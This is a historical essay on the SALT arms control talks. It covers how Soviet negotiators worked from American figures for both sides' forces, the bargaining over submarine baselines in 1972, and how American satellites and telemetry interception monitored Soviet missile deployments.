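# Soviet use of American force figures in SALT, the protection of satellite monitoring, and the lessons for AI agreements

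## SALT and what each side knew about the other

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate caps on their long-range nuclear weapons. SALT I ran from November 1969 to 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited launchers for the missiles themselves. SALT II opened in November 1972 and produced a treaty that President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty never entered into force, although both governments undertook to observe it for a time.

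The American government published the size of its nuclear forces every year in a booklet that anyone could buy. The Soviet government treated the same facts about its own forces as state secrets, and for nearly the whole decade it withheld them even in talks about how many weapons each country should have.

### What the agreements limited

The negotiators mostly counted launchers, which are the silos, submarine tubes and mobile platforms that fire missiles. A silo is fixed in place, so it is easier to count than a missile, which can be hidden in a shed.

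An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that can reach one superpower's territory from the other's. *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the full text of the 1979 treaty published by the American Presidency Project, sets the threshold at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern edge of the continental United States and the north-western edge of the continental Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) does a similar job from a submarine. Heavy bombers are aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons between continents. The treaty lists the types then in service as the B-52 and B-1 on the American side and the Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev on the Soviet side.

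MIRV stands for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle", and a missile with MIRVs carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Telemetry is the radio data that a missile sends to the ground during a test flight to show its designers how it performed, and others with the right antennas can record it too.

The State Department (1972) set out the SALT I terms article by article in a letter to Nixon. The ABM Treaty had no end date. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. The Interim Agreement was to last five years while the two sides negotiated a fuller agreement. It barred both countries from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers and set a ceiling on each country's submarine launchers. A country could reach its ceiling only by scrapping older launchers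 as it added new ones.

| Interim Agreement, 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers on the day of signing | 1,054 | about 1,618 (American estimate) |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet numbers are larger in every row. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Defense Department's official history, attributes this to the American lead in technology: the United States had more warheads, more accurate missiles and MIRVs, none of which the Interim Agreement restricted. The agreement also didn't cover bombers, where the United States was ahead too.

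In SALT II, the two sides tried to replace the freeze with equal totals. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed. The 1979 treaty kept the 2,400 limit but required a cut to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, each side could have up to 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles combined. No more than 1,200 of these could be MIRVed missile launchers, and no more than 820 of those launchers could be on land.

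The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then stopped the treaty in the Senate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the talks, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put off its debate, and later that year each government said it would comply if the other did. The arrangement lasted until May 1986, when President Ronald Reagan, who had accused the Soviet Union of violations, announced that SALT limits would no longer determine the size of American forces.

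### A published arsenal and a secret one

In its 1972 letter explaining the agreement, the State Department wrote that the United States "had" 1,054 ICBM launchers and that the Soviet total was "estimated to be about 1,618". The president had already signed the agreement, yet the department could give an exact number only for the American side.

The estimates had been much rougher a few years earlier. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara listed 934 American ICBM launchers and 310 to 364 Soviet ones for 1966, and projected a Soviet total of 660 to 1,000 for 1971. That projection was too low. According to the State Department summary *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviets had around 1,000 ICBMs when the talks began in 1969 and around 1,500 when SALT I ended.

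A Soviet analyst could get the American figures more easily. Elliot Richardson (1973) presented the coming year's forces and budget to a House committee in *Annual Defense Department Report FY 1974*, and the Government Printing Office sold the text by mail for $2.10. One table lists 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 54 Titan II ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles, with actual figures for June 1972 and planned ones for the next two summers, and shows bomber squadrons falling from 30 to 28. Richardson also reported that the Navy was converting 31 submarines to carry the MIRVed Poseidon missile (with the number of conversions for each year), that the Air Force was replacing 550 older Minuteman missiles with the MIRVed Minuteman III, and that strategic forces would cost $7.44 billion.

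Richardson also published American estimates of Soviet forces, which may have interested Moscow even more. He reported 1,527 operational Soviet ICBM launchers and 91 new silos under construction, which add up to 1,618, the State Department's figure from the year before. Soviet officers knew the true number, so they could use the booklet to check how accurate the American intelligence agencies were. They could also see where those agencies were unsure. Richardson wrote that it was too early to know exactly which missiles would go into the new silos, and that a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, was probably meant for targets near the Soviet Union, though he could not rule out an intercontinental role.

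Published congressional hearings also revealed some of the politics behind the talks. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, who directed the US arms control agency, briefed senators in secret in November 1977 on the progress of SALT II. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978) came out the following May with the sensitive passages removed, more than a year before the talks ended. Six months after the briefings, a Soviet negotiator could therefore read an edited version of what Vance and Warnke had told the senators. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1972) is also the record of a closed hearing, which the Defense Department reviewed and cleared for publication.

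The press was quicker. Aviation Week (1972), a trade magazine, ran a breakdown of the money requested for individual weapon systems within days of the budget reaching Congress. News magazines also carried leaks. Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap* reported an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had or was preparing 1,350 ICBMs. The Pentagon had leaked the estimate to keep Americans from underrating the Soviet build-up. The article even said the information came mainly from spy satellites.

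American openness had limits. In the published version of the Pentagon's history, rows of x's still replace details of the Poseidon's warheads and accuracy that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger discussed over breakfast in 1974. The United States disclosed the number of its weapons, their names, their cost and its plans for the next few years, which were the things SALT was about.

The Soviet government issued no annual report of this kind, and its military budget was no substitute. Robert Perry, a Rand Corporation analyst, noted in *The Faces of Verification* (1977), a paper for a conference near London, that Moscow had never published its military spending in any detail, and that Western observers widely believed the announced total left out large sums. Soviet diplomats still proposed budget cuts as a form of disarmament more than twenty times between 1946 and 1977. The British diplomat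 Sir Donald Maitland asked in 1973 who would take seriously "arbitrary and unverifiable deductions from an unknown quantity".

Even the names of weapons had passed in only one direction, from the Americans to the Soviets. The 1979 treaty notes that the Soviet side knew each American missile by the same name. It lists two names for each MIRVed Soviet missile because the Americans had been using their own labels, such as SS-18 for the missile the Soviets called the RS-20.

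### Why inspectors could not go and look

On-site inspection could have supplied the missing figures, and American negotiators asked for some form of it from 1946 onward, in talks on nuclear tests, troops in Europe and weapons in space. According to Perry, the Soviets usually answered that any inspection before "general and complete disarmament" amounted to an excuse for espionage. For example, a 1955 Soviet proposal on military budgets offered a control commission "unimpeded access" to the budget records, but only if all the major powers first accepted general and complete disarmament.

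The refusal was not quite absolute. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, the Soviet Union itself suggested aerial reconnaissance and observation posts along the border between East and West. Its attitude to observation from space also changed quickly. In 1960 a Soviet writer in a Moscow journal called satellite intelligence-gathering unlawful. By July 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was suggesting to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in checking a ban on nuclear tests.

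The United States was slower to accept verification without on-site inspection. Some American arms control officials argued as early as 1965 that the country could check limits on missile launchers without sending inspectors to the Soviet Union. Warnke, then at the Pentagon, said so publicly in October 1967. From July 1968 the government was privately ready to accept an agreement on those terms, but it officially kept asking for inspection until 1970, when the Soviet side ruled it out for good.

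The Soviet complaint about espionage was probably sincere, at least in part. An inspector who lifts the nose cone of a missile to count the warheads also sees how they are made, and Perry doubted that the Americans would have let Soviet inspectors do that in American silos. But Perry also gave a simpler reason for the Soviet position, taken from the journalist John Newhouse's history of SALT I. The Soviet Union had little to gain from inspection because the Americans hid so little that Soviet officials could already learn most of what they wanted about American forces. They would have been revealing their own secrets in exchange for information they could get openly.

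### Monitoring, verification and national technical means

With inspectors excluded, each country had to rely on what it could detect from outside. Diplomats call this "national technical means" (NTM), meaning a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which collect evidence without anyone entering the other state's territory. Perry traced the expression to the test-ban talks of the early 1960s and credited the word "technical" to the Soviet side. The word was usefully vague, and both SALT I agreements relied on the phrase even though neither government had officially described what it covered.

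Monitoring is gathering evidence about what the other side is doing, and verification is judging from that evidence whether it is keeping the agreement. For example, under SALT I a country modernising a silo could not enlarge its dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. Photographing the silo and estimating its new width is monitoring. Verification includes deciding whether the change breaks the rule, given the measurement error and the imprecision of "10 to 15", and whether to complain about it.

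Intelligence agencies did the monitoring, and other officials judged compliance. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, American officials from several departments compared the intelligence with the terms of the agreement. If something looked wrong, a working group of the National Security Council made recommendations, and the president made the final decision. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) called monitoring "only the first step" and said that detecting a violation would count for little if the government lacked the will to act on it.

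The first step could also go wrong in both directions. The same senators recalled the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that American analysts had mistakenly reported, and later cases in which the Soviet Union deployed weapons faster than the analysts expected. They thought the record had improved since 1970 as the equipment got better, but warned that it could not offer certainty.

This left the two governments in unequal positions. Newhouse judged that American negotiators could neither propose nor accept a limit that the United States could not check with reasonably high confidence, while Soviet negotiators, facing an open society, had less to worry about. Setting a limit also required figures for both sides. The United States had published an official figure for its own forces in a $2.10 booklet, but the Soviet Union would not say what it had, so the figure available for Soviet forces was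 an American estimate.

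## How Soviet negotiators worked from American figures

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout the SALT years, said that in the whole history of the talks "not a single time did the Russians mention a figure" for their own nuclear arms. By his account, the Soviet side waited for the Americans to offer a figure, then accepted or rejected it, or sometimes added or subtracted. All the numbers and weapon names came from the Americans. Dobrynin was speaking in May 1994 at Musgrove Plantation in Georgia, where former officials from both countries met to work out what had gone wrong between Carter and Brezhnev. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) contains the transcript.

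Dobrynin conceded a few sentences later that he was exaggerating how mechanical Soviet diplomacy had been, and some of what he described had happened more than twenty years before. American records of the 1972 talks show that most of the numbers in the argument over missile submarines, the last large item in SALT I, did come from the American side. But Moscow also asserted one number for its own fleet, which is hard to reconcile with "not a single time".

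### From an American estimate to a Soviet paper

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discussed submarines privately with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, while the two delegations met in Helsinki and Vienna. Dobrynin was willing to talk about the form of a limit, but the numbers came from Kissinger's side. Kissinger reported in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Dobrynin saw three "intellectual" possibilities: no limit on submarines, a limit on their number, or a limit on all missiles that let each side choose between land and sea. In another conversation, which the Office of the Historian published as *Memorandum of Conversation*, the two men discussed limiting each country to 41 modern submarines, the number in the American fleet.

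Over lunch at the Soviet embassy on 9 March 1972, Kissinger suggested to Dobrynin ways the Soviet number could rise. According to Kissinger's notes, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day, a later cut-off date would add some submarines, and converting old ones would add six more. Thinking aloud, he said the Soviet Union might also trade in a few of its oldest land missiles for submarines. Dobrynin asked what total his country would then be allowed. Kissinger did not know and promised to find out.

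The submarine classes had American names. The old submarines were the G-class, with diesel engines, and the H-class, with nuclear reactors. Most of them carried three missiles each. The modern ones were the Y-class, which carried 12 or 16.

Brezhnev later handed Kissinger a paper that listed 62 submarines and 950 launchers for the Soviet Union. Kissinger thought the Soviets were repeating his own figures. In Moscow on 25 May, he explained to Soviet officials how the Americans had reached 62, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations* records the discussion almost line by line. The Americans had started with the 41 to 43 modern submarines they thought the Soviet Union had. They then added enough submarines to replace the missiles on the G- and H-class, which made 48, and enough to replace the SS-7 and SS-8, the oldest Soviet ICBMs, which made 62. Kissinger added that it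 made no difference to him how the Soviets had arrived at 62.

A Soviet paper gave a figure that the Americans had calculated from their own estimate. Moscow could accept that figure without saying whether the underlying estimate was correct.

The Soviet side did sometimes propose numbers for a limit. On 5 April it sent the White House a note on missile defences, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that proposed a ceiling of 225 interceptor launchers. But the same note described the Soviet silos to be defended as 50 percent of the number at one American base. The reader could work out the Soviet entitlement from the American figure, so Moscow did not have to say how many silos were in any Soviet missile field. Dobrynin's remark makes most sense as a claim about existing weapons, whose numbers Soviet negotiators avoided stating even when they were willing to bargain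 over ceilings.

Nixon and Brezhnev also relied on the American side for figures when they discussed submarines at the Moscow summit. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nixon asks how many G- and H-class submarines there are, and Kissinger replies that he won't tell the General Secretary "or he will get angry again". Nobody seems to have expected Brezhnev to supply the number, although the submarines were Soviet. Brezhnev described them as pre-1964 boats with three missiles each and all sorts of engine defects, but he gave no number, calling them only "a certain group".

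### Soldiers who knew and diplomats who did not

On the second morning at Musgrove, Dobrynin again brought up the names of weapons. In the transcript held by the National Security Archive, he says that Soviet diplomats did not even know what their own weapons were called. His example was the Backfire bomber, a version of the Tu-22. He always used the Western name in his telegrams to Moscow because the Russian name was secret and he did not know it. He saw the aircraft only in a photograph in an American magazine. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, why diplomats who worked on the negotiations could not visit a factory or an airfield to see what they were talking about. That was impossible because the bombers were top secret.

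Savranskaya and Welch report that Dobrynin said he and his friends in the Foreign Ministry knew about nuclear war only from American sources. The General Staff, which planned for such a war, did not share its thinking with them. When Americans talked to him about first strikes and retaliation, he could not always tell whether they were serious or trying to impress him, and he had trouble explaining to Moscow what they meant. After years of using American terms, he said, he began half-consciously to believe that the Americans knew more than he did about Soviet weapons.

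The best-known story about this divide comes from Newhouse's history, *Cold Dawn*. Graham Allison (1974) retold it in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, for The Washington Monthly. At a formal session early in the talks, the head of the Soviet delegation, Deputy Foreign Minister Vladimir Semenov, became confused about which missile was larger, the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9. The SS-9 was enormous and the Minuteman rather small. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the delegation's senior officer, interrupted to correct him. Ogarkov then urged an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, since "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

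The evidence for Ogarkov's request is weaker than the evidence for Semenov's mistake, which he made in front of both delegations. Ogarkov spoke to one American, and the public learned of the request from a journalist who belonged to neither delegation. Still, the request fits what Dobrynin said two decades later about his own ministry.

Raymond Garthoff's recollections support part of the Ogarkov story. Garthoff was the executive secretary of the American delegation in SALT I, spoke Russian, and held most of the informal conversations with the Soviet delegates. In the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's interview *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), he recalled that Semenov, the Soviet chairman, would not hold the exploratory talks that Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, wanted. Semenov privately chose two of his people to talk to Garthoff instead. Garthoff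 thought this kept Semenov away from subjects in which he had little expertise. It also protected him, because he could disown anything an aide had said. Semenov might therefore have avoided talking about missiles out of caution as well as ignorance, a possibility the Ogarkov story alone does not suggest.

A small piece of evidence also comes from the argument on 25 May 1972, when Dobrynin complained that Kissinger had never mentioned the G-class to him. Kissinger answered that he had, but that Dobrynin "didn't pretend to know all the details".

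Soviet diplomats relied on American figures, but the Soviet Union as a whole did not. According to Dobrynin, the military developed the Soviet negotiating positions, and perhaps five or six men had the whole picture. Soldiers, diplomats and KGB officers worked well together on the delegation in Geneva, he said, but the soldiers did not always tell the others everything, and may not have known everything themselves. Dobrynin was a diplomat with a grievance, and other former Soviet officials at Musgrove disagreed about how things had worked. He placed himself between the generals, who described orderly planning, and a Foreign Ministry colleague who said there had been none.

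Leonid Smirnov, the deputy prime minister responsible for the arms industry, did not depend on American information. He knew the Soviet submarines well, but on 25 May he asked Kissinger what "H-class" meant. In his memoirs, which the Office of the Historian quotes, Kissinger explained that Smirnov had to ask because the term was American. When Kissinger checked that a Soviet offer covered the H-class, Smirnov said yes, "if you classify our appropriate submarines as H".

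Unlike the General Staff, Soviet diplomats usually could not check an American number against the true one. The American figures they used also varied widely in quality. For American forces, they had official totals and detailed press reports. Brezhnev told Nixon he had read in the Washington Post about ten new American submarines with 24 missiles each, and asked how this fitted the agreement. Kissinger replied with a schedule: one submarine in 1979, two in 1980, and all ten by 1982 or 1983. For Soviet forces, the diplomats had the figures that American negotiators gave them. These were estimates, which the Americans sometimes altered to suit a proposal before presenting them.

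### Forty-eight submarines

The Soviet Union said nothing about its submarines until mid-May 1972. On 17 May, Kissinger (1972) cabled Smith the text of an instruction that Moscow had just sent to its delegation. Under the instruction, launchers beyond those on "the 48 modern submarines operational and under construction" would enter service only as replacements for older ones. Taken at face value, the figure of 48 is the Soviet Union's own count of the modern missile submarines it had or was building.

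The Americans did not believe the Soviet figure of 48 submarines. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972), a set of tables dated 22 May, puts the number of modern submarines at 41 to 43, with 41 as the best estimate. Kissinger (1972) told Smith in a backchannel message of 21 May that the United States could not accept 48, and that 41 to 43 "corresponds to real situation".

Both sides had accepted a ceiling of 62 modern submarines but were arguing about the baseline, the point above which the Soviet Union would have to scrap an old launcher for every new one. With a baseline of 48, it could build about six more submarines without scrapping anything.

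The three people who discussed the figure of 48 submarines in Moscow each gave it a different origin. Kissinger said he had calculated the figure himself, and that it included submarines the Soviet Union could have only after it had converted the G- and H-class. Smirnov said it was an American proposal that Moscow had received on 17 March. Brezhnev told Nixon it was compensation for geography. By Brezhnev's account, Nixon had fairly agreed that the Soviet Union could have seven more submarines than the United States, which had 41.

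Brezhnev's version suggests that 48 was the number of submarines the Soviet Union was entitled to, and never a count of those it had. He set it beside the 44 that the United States could have, and he asked Nixon to "confirm 48, on which we agreed". He would not have needed Nixon to confirm the size of the Soviet fleet. Moscow most likely took the number from the earlier bargaining and wrote it into the instruction as if it described existing submarines. This is an inference, because the General Staff's own count does not appear in the exchange.

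The words "under construction" leave some room for doubt. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, reported that on 3 May the Americans had offered a definition covering submarines on building ways, in launch basins, being fitted out or on sea trials. The Soviets had discussed it but not accepted it. If they counted submarines from an earlier stage, such as the first steel in the workshop, they could have reached a higher number honestly.

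Dobrynin's "not a single time" is therefore too strong, because Moscow did give a figure for its own submarines in writing, and Dobrynin himself handed the text to Kissinger. His other claim, that all the numbers were American, is more defensible, because even Moscow's figure of 48 was American if Kissinger and Smirnov were right about its origin.

### How 740 ended up in the Protocol

The final bargaining took place in two sessions on 25 May. By then the Americans had proposed counting launchers instead of submarines, with a baseline of 740. Smirnov first tried to raise the figure to 768 by multiplying 48 submarines by 16 launchers. He said he wasn't insisting on the extra 28, but preferred to have an even number on each submarine.

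Neither his multiplication nor the figure of 48 submarines was based on a count. The CIA believed that nine to twelve of the newer submarines had only 12 launchers each. If it was right, even a fleet of 48 could have carried at most 732 launchers.

Smith explained to Kissinger that his delegation had chosen the American figure of 740 from a range of estimates, so it was not a count either. The CIA's estimate for the modern submarines was 608 to 652 launchers. Adding 100 on the old G- and H-class submarines gave a range of 708 to 752, and 740 was "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" towards the top. It was also close to the 741 left after subtracting the 209 old ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had to trade in from the ceiling of 950.

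Smirnov then accepted Smith's figure of 740, but the Soviet draft applied it only to nuclear-powered submarines, while Smith had also counted the diesel-powered G-class. During the afternoon, Kissinger noticed that "nuclear" would at least cover the old H-class, and Smirnov said this had always been the Soviet position. Kissinger later wrote that neither he nor the American delegation had realized before then that the word covered the H-class. After the ballet, Gromyko and Smirnov still refused to include the G-class. Kissinger suggested leaving its missiles out of the count unless the Soviet Union replaced them with modern ones.

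The Interim Agreement's Protocol, which set the submarine limits, followed the Soviet wording. *1972 SALT I* (1972) reproduces the text, which treats new Soviet launchers as replacements once there are more than 740 "on nuclear-powered submarines, operational and under construction".

| Soviet missile submarines, May 1972 | Submarines | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| American estimate: modern only | 41–43 | 608–652 |
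| American estimate: all nuclear-powered | 50–52 | 638–682 |
| American estimate: all, including diesel | 72–74 | 708–752 |
| Soviet claim: modern only | 48 | 768 |
| Protocol baseline: all nuclear-powered | none stated | 740 |
| Protocol ceiling | 62 modern | 950 |

The second row adds the CIA's figures for the H-class to those for the modern submarines. It shows what the Soviet side gained by keeping the American figure of 740 and changing the wording that defined what it referred to. On the American estimate, the Soviet Union had 638 to 682 launchers on nuclear-powered submarines, so a baseline of 740 let it add between 58 and 102 before it had to scrap anything.

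Kissinger could also point to a gain. With the H-class counted in the total, the Soviet Union would have to dismantle 240 older missiles to reach 950 modern ones. It could instead keep the 30 missiles on the H-class and have 920 modern ones. According to Kissinger's memoirs, it chose to keep them.

The American delegation had also offered a way to do without a baseline. Its proposal of 22 May would have treated the next Soviet submarine as a replacement, whatever the size of the existing fleet. Smith considered this the best arrangement. It would have kept the Soviet count secret, since nobody would have needed to know it. But it didn't allow for extra submarines, and the Soviets chose a number that did.

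### What a yes or a no gives away

Even if the Americans supplied every number, the Soviet side could still reveal information about its forces through its answers. How much an answer revealed would depend on the question, as the following example with invented figures shows.

Suppose American analysts are sure that the Soviet Union has between 40 and 47 submarines, and think all eight possibilities equally likely. They ask whether the number is 43 or lower. A truthful answer, whether yes or no, leaves four possibilities. If the Soviet government truthfully answered two more questions of this kind, it would reveal the exact number.

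Suppose the Americans ask whether Moscow would accept 43 submarines as a baseline. Moscow wants the baseline as high as possible and will never accept one below its true number. If it says yes, the Americans can rule out 44 to 47. They learn very little if it says no, because a country with 46 submarines would refuse, but so might a country with 40 that hoped for a better offer. If Moscow refuses 43 and then accepts 46, the Americans can rule out only 47.

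The SALT negotiators were usually asking the second kind of question, so Soviet answers revealed more about what Moscow wanted than about what it had. Even a direct confirmation could be ambiguous. Late on 25 May, Kissinger asked whether the remaining dispute was over 70 missiles on the G-class, and said the Soviets did not have to confirm the figure. "This is right," said Gromyko, and added that those missiles had never been included. The CIA's tables also list 70 launchers for the G-class. But Gromyko may only have been agreeing about what the dispute was, and given how little his ministry knew, he may not have had his own figure to check against.

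### What silence gained and what it cost

Because the Soviets did not correct American figures, mistakes in them could persist. In the spring of 1972, *Memorandum From Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt*, by two members of Kissinger's staff, warned him that the intelligence agencies had made a large mistake. The agencies had unanimously reported that the Soviet Union was building Y-class submarines faster and had started on the 42nd. Newer photographs showed that production had slowed while the shipyards made the design longer. By then the Soviets had heard the wrong figures, partly from press leaks and partly from Smith, who had mentioned them to Semenov. Any Soviet officer who knew the shipyards could see that the Americans had misread them. The Soviets did not correct the error, and the Americans discovered it from their own photographs.

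But the same episode may have deprived the Soviet side of a better offer. The United States was proposing to freeze the modern submarine force at its size on the day of signature, which it thought would leave the Soviet Union with 43 to 45 modern submarines and 690 to 720 launchers. The corrected figures were 41 submarines and about 604 launchers, so the offer allowed roughly 90 to 115 fewer launchers than the Americans supposed. The Soviet side could not point this out without revealing the slowdown. On 6 April Dobrynin told Kissinger only that Moscow had studied the matter and would find it very difficult to include submarines. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt suspected that the wrong estimates had contributed to this resistance, and wrote that the United States had "confused the Soviets with our specific, but inflated figures". They recommended a more generous proposal, though it is impossible to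 know whether a franker Soviet answer would have produced one sooner.

Soviet negotiators who worked from American figures also had to work with American categories. The sorting of Soviet submarines into G, H and Y determined which missiles counted, and on 25 May, the day before the agreement was signed, Smirnov had to establish what the letters meant. Some of these categories lasted, and Kissinger's compromise over the G-class reappears in the 1979 treaty published by the American Presidency Project. That treaty counts launchers on any nuclear-powered submarine, and launchers of modern missiles on a submarine of any type. Using American categories did not always hurt the Soviet Union, as the 740 figure shows, but it required a negotiator who understood the American terms well enough to see what could be changed, as Smirnov did.

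The Soviet speaker was usually a diplomat. Dobrynin, who was one, thought secrecy had made him bad at his job. Moscow would tell him to state a position and not to compromise, without telling him which parts of it mattered. He used meetings with Kissinger's successors to learn what the issues were. If he did not know what two weapons did, he could repeat an answer about them but could not explore a trade between them. When a Soviet general told him that one missile was equivalent to five of another, he had no counterargument.

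Withholding figures had another disadvantage, which appeared only when Moscow wanted the Americans to believe a number. The Soviets said they had 48 submarines but offered no list to support the figure, and they had given the Americans no earlier figures that could have been checked and found accurate. Kissinger told Gromyko and Smirnov that they were welcome to say they had 48. The U.S. government did not believe it and went on using the CIA's estimate.

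## How the United States counted Soviet weapons from outside

The CIA built its estimates of Soviet forces mostly from satellite photographs and filled some gaps by recording Soviet radio signals. Before the CIA could count a silo, a satellite had to photograph it in daylight and clear weather, the film had to get back to Earth, and someone had to recognise the silo in the picture. The United States was reluctant to sign limits that it could not check this way, so what its satellites could photograph affected the wording of the treaties.

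### Cameras and antennas

CORONA, the first American photographic satellite, returned its first film in August 1960, in a capsule that an aircraft caught in mid-air near Hawaii. The CIA (1995) wrote that this mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. But only 12 of the program's first 30 missions produced anything useful. The earliest camera could resolve objects about 12 metres across, and by 1967 engineers had reduced this to 1.5 metres.

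CORONA could search huge areas and reveal a new airfield, a submarine or a silo under construction, but its pictures were too coarse to show how well a weapon worked. A second satellite, GAMBIT, made up for this by photographing a small number of known sites in detail, according to *Arms control and satellites*, a Space Review history drawn from declassified memos of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites. The NRO first launched GAMBIT in 1963. Analysts could measure a missile or a bomber in GAMBIT's pictures and estimate how far it could fly or how much it could carry.

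HEXAGON began taking over the searching from CORONA in June 1971. The Rand analyst Robert Perry wrote in *Breakout Warning* (1977), a top-secret report for the US arms control agency, that HEXAGON could resolve objects about 75 centimetres across in a strip 300 miles wide, while a GAMBIT picture covered about five miles.

Cameras could not show how a missile behaved in flight, so the United States recorded telemetry from Soviet missile tests. It used ground stations around the edges of the Soviet Union, and ships and aircraft under the paths of the test warheads. From June 1970, a satellite called RHYOLITE also collected telemetry from orbit. Perry pointed out that this method was weak because it depended on the Soviet Union to keep transmitting signals that others could read. The Soviet Union later encrypted some of these signals.

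| Method | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| CORONA, later HEXAGON | New silos, launch sites, airfields and submarines across the country | Anything under cloud or a roof; how well a weapon worked |
| GAMBIT | The size and details of objects at known sites | Sites that nobody had found; the warheads inside a missile |
| Telemetry interception | The performance of a missile in a test flight | How many missiles existed; tests without readable signals |
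| Satellites that recorded radar signals | New radars and new ways of operating them | Radars that were switched off |

The Guided Missiles and Astronautics Intelligence Committee, an interagency body, used the evidence to keep a running tally organised by "complex", a group of launchers with their support buildings. Its *Evaluations of Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment 23rd Revision*, from the 1960s, reported more silos under construction at known complexes but no new complexes, so the total stayed at 25.

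The count's accuracy depended on recent satellite photographs. Ten editions earlier, in the *Evaluations of Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment 13th Revision*, the same committee could not say whether an apparent slowdown in Soviet construction was real, because it had received no satellite coverage since the 12th. For the 12th, it had usable photographs of only 12 of the 18 ICBM complexes then known.

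### What it meant to find nothing

By 1968 the analysts were much more confident. An intelligence report that year stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. According to a CIA history quoted in The Space Review, the analysts were confident because they believed CORONA would have photographed an ICBM if one had been there.

The absence of a missile complex from satellite photographs can be good evidence that there isn't one. Building a complex means digging up a lot of ground over many months, and satellites return several times during the work. For a complex to go unseen, every one of those missions would have to miss it.

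The chance of missing it every time is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Let p be the probability that one look at a site reveals it, so that the probability of missing it is 1 − p. If the looks are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another, the probability that two looks both miss is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n looks during construction it is:

(1 − p)^n

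Perry gave the average cloud cover over the Soviet Union as 60 percent, so suppose a site has a 40 percent chance of being visible on any one mission. Suppose also that an interpreter recognises a silo under construction in three out of four clear pictures, which is an invented figure. Each mission then has a 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 chance of finding the silo. If the work stays recognisable for about a year and six missions photograph the area once each in that time, which is close to CORONA's pace in 1969, the chance of missing the silo is 0.7^6, or about 12 percent. Photographing the area twelve times lowers that chance to 1.4 percent, and thirteen times lowers it to just under 1 percent.

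Cloud limits how much easier it is to find a complex of ten silos than a single silo, because cloud that hides one silo usually hides its neighbours too. Suppose cloud covers either all ten silos or none of them. On a clear day the interpreter would almost certainly notice at least one silo, so six missions would miss the complex only if all six met cloud. The chance of that is 0.6^6, or nearly 5 percent. If all sixty looks (six at each of ten silos) were independent, the chance of missing the whole complex would be 0.7^60, or about one in two billion.

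A 5 percent chance of missing a complex still supports the 1968 judgement reasonably well. If an analyst had initially put the chance of a new complex at 10 percent, six missions that found nothing should lower it to about half a percent. The calculation is (0.1 × 0.047) / (0.1 × 0.047 + 0.9), where 0.9 is the initial chance that there was nothing to find.

More missions eventually solve the problem of weather, but they don't help when interpreters fail to understand what they are looking at. Perry gave the example of underground grain stores, whose construction American satellites photographed for several years. Interpreters either misread the pictures or did not notice the sites until emigrants from the Soviet Union told the Americans where they were. If 5 percent of sites look like something harmless, or sit under the roof of an ordinary factory, the chance of missing a site picked at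 random never falls below 5 percent, however many missions are flown.

The Soviet Union could also choose when to hide things. By Perry's account, Soviet trackers had learned by 1975 to tell HEXAGON and GAMBIT apart by their orbits. They left some equipment in view of HEXAGON, then covered or moved it when GAMBIT, which had a better camera, passed over. Earlier, the two satellites had swapped their usual orbital inclinations, which apparently confused the trackers, and GAMBIT photographed things the Soviets had concealed from it. For 60 to 90 days a year, in short stretches, neither satellite was operating.

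Perry was writing about "breakout", a secret build-up that would suddenly overturn the balance of forces, so his job was to look for weaknesses. He still concluded that the satellites were adequate for checking the agreements already in force, as long as nobody interfered with the satellites and Soviet concealment did not increase.

The CIA (1970) reported in a memo that American satellites had identified 215 new silos at existing ICBM complexes between March 1969 and March 1970, and that CORONA had found 169 of them. The satellites also identified 65 new silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two fields for shorter-range missiles, and CORONA found 57 of those. In total, CORONA found 226 of the 280 new silos, or about 81 percent.

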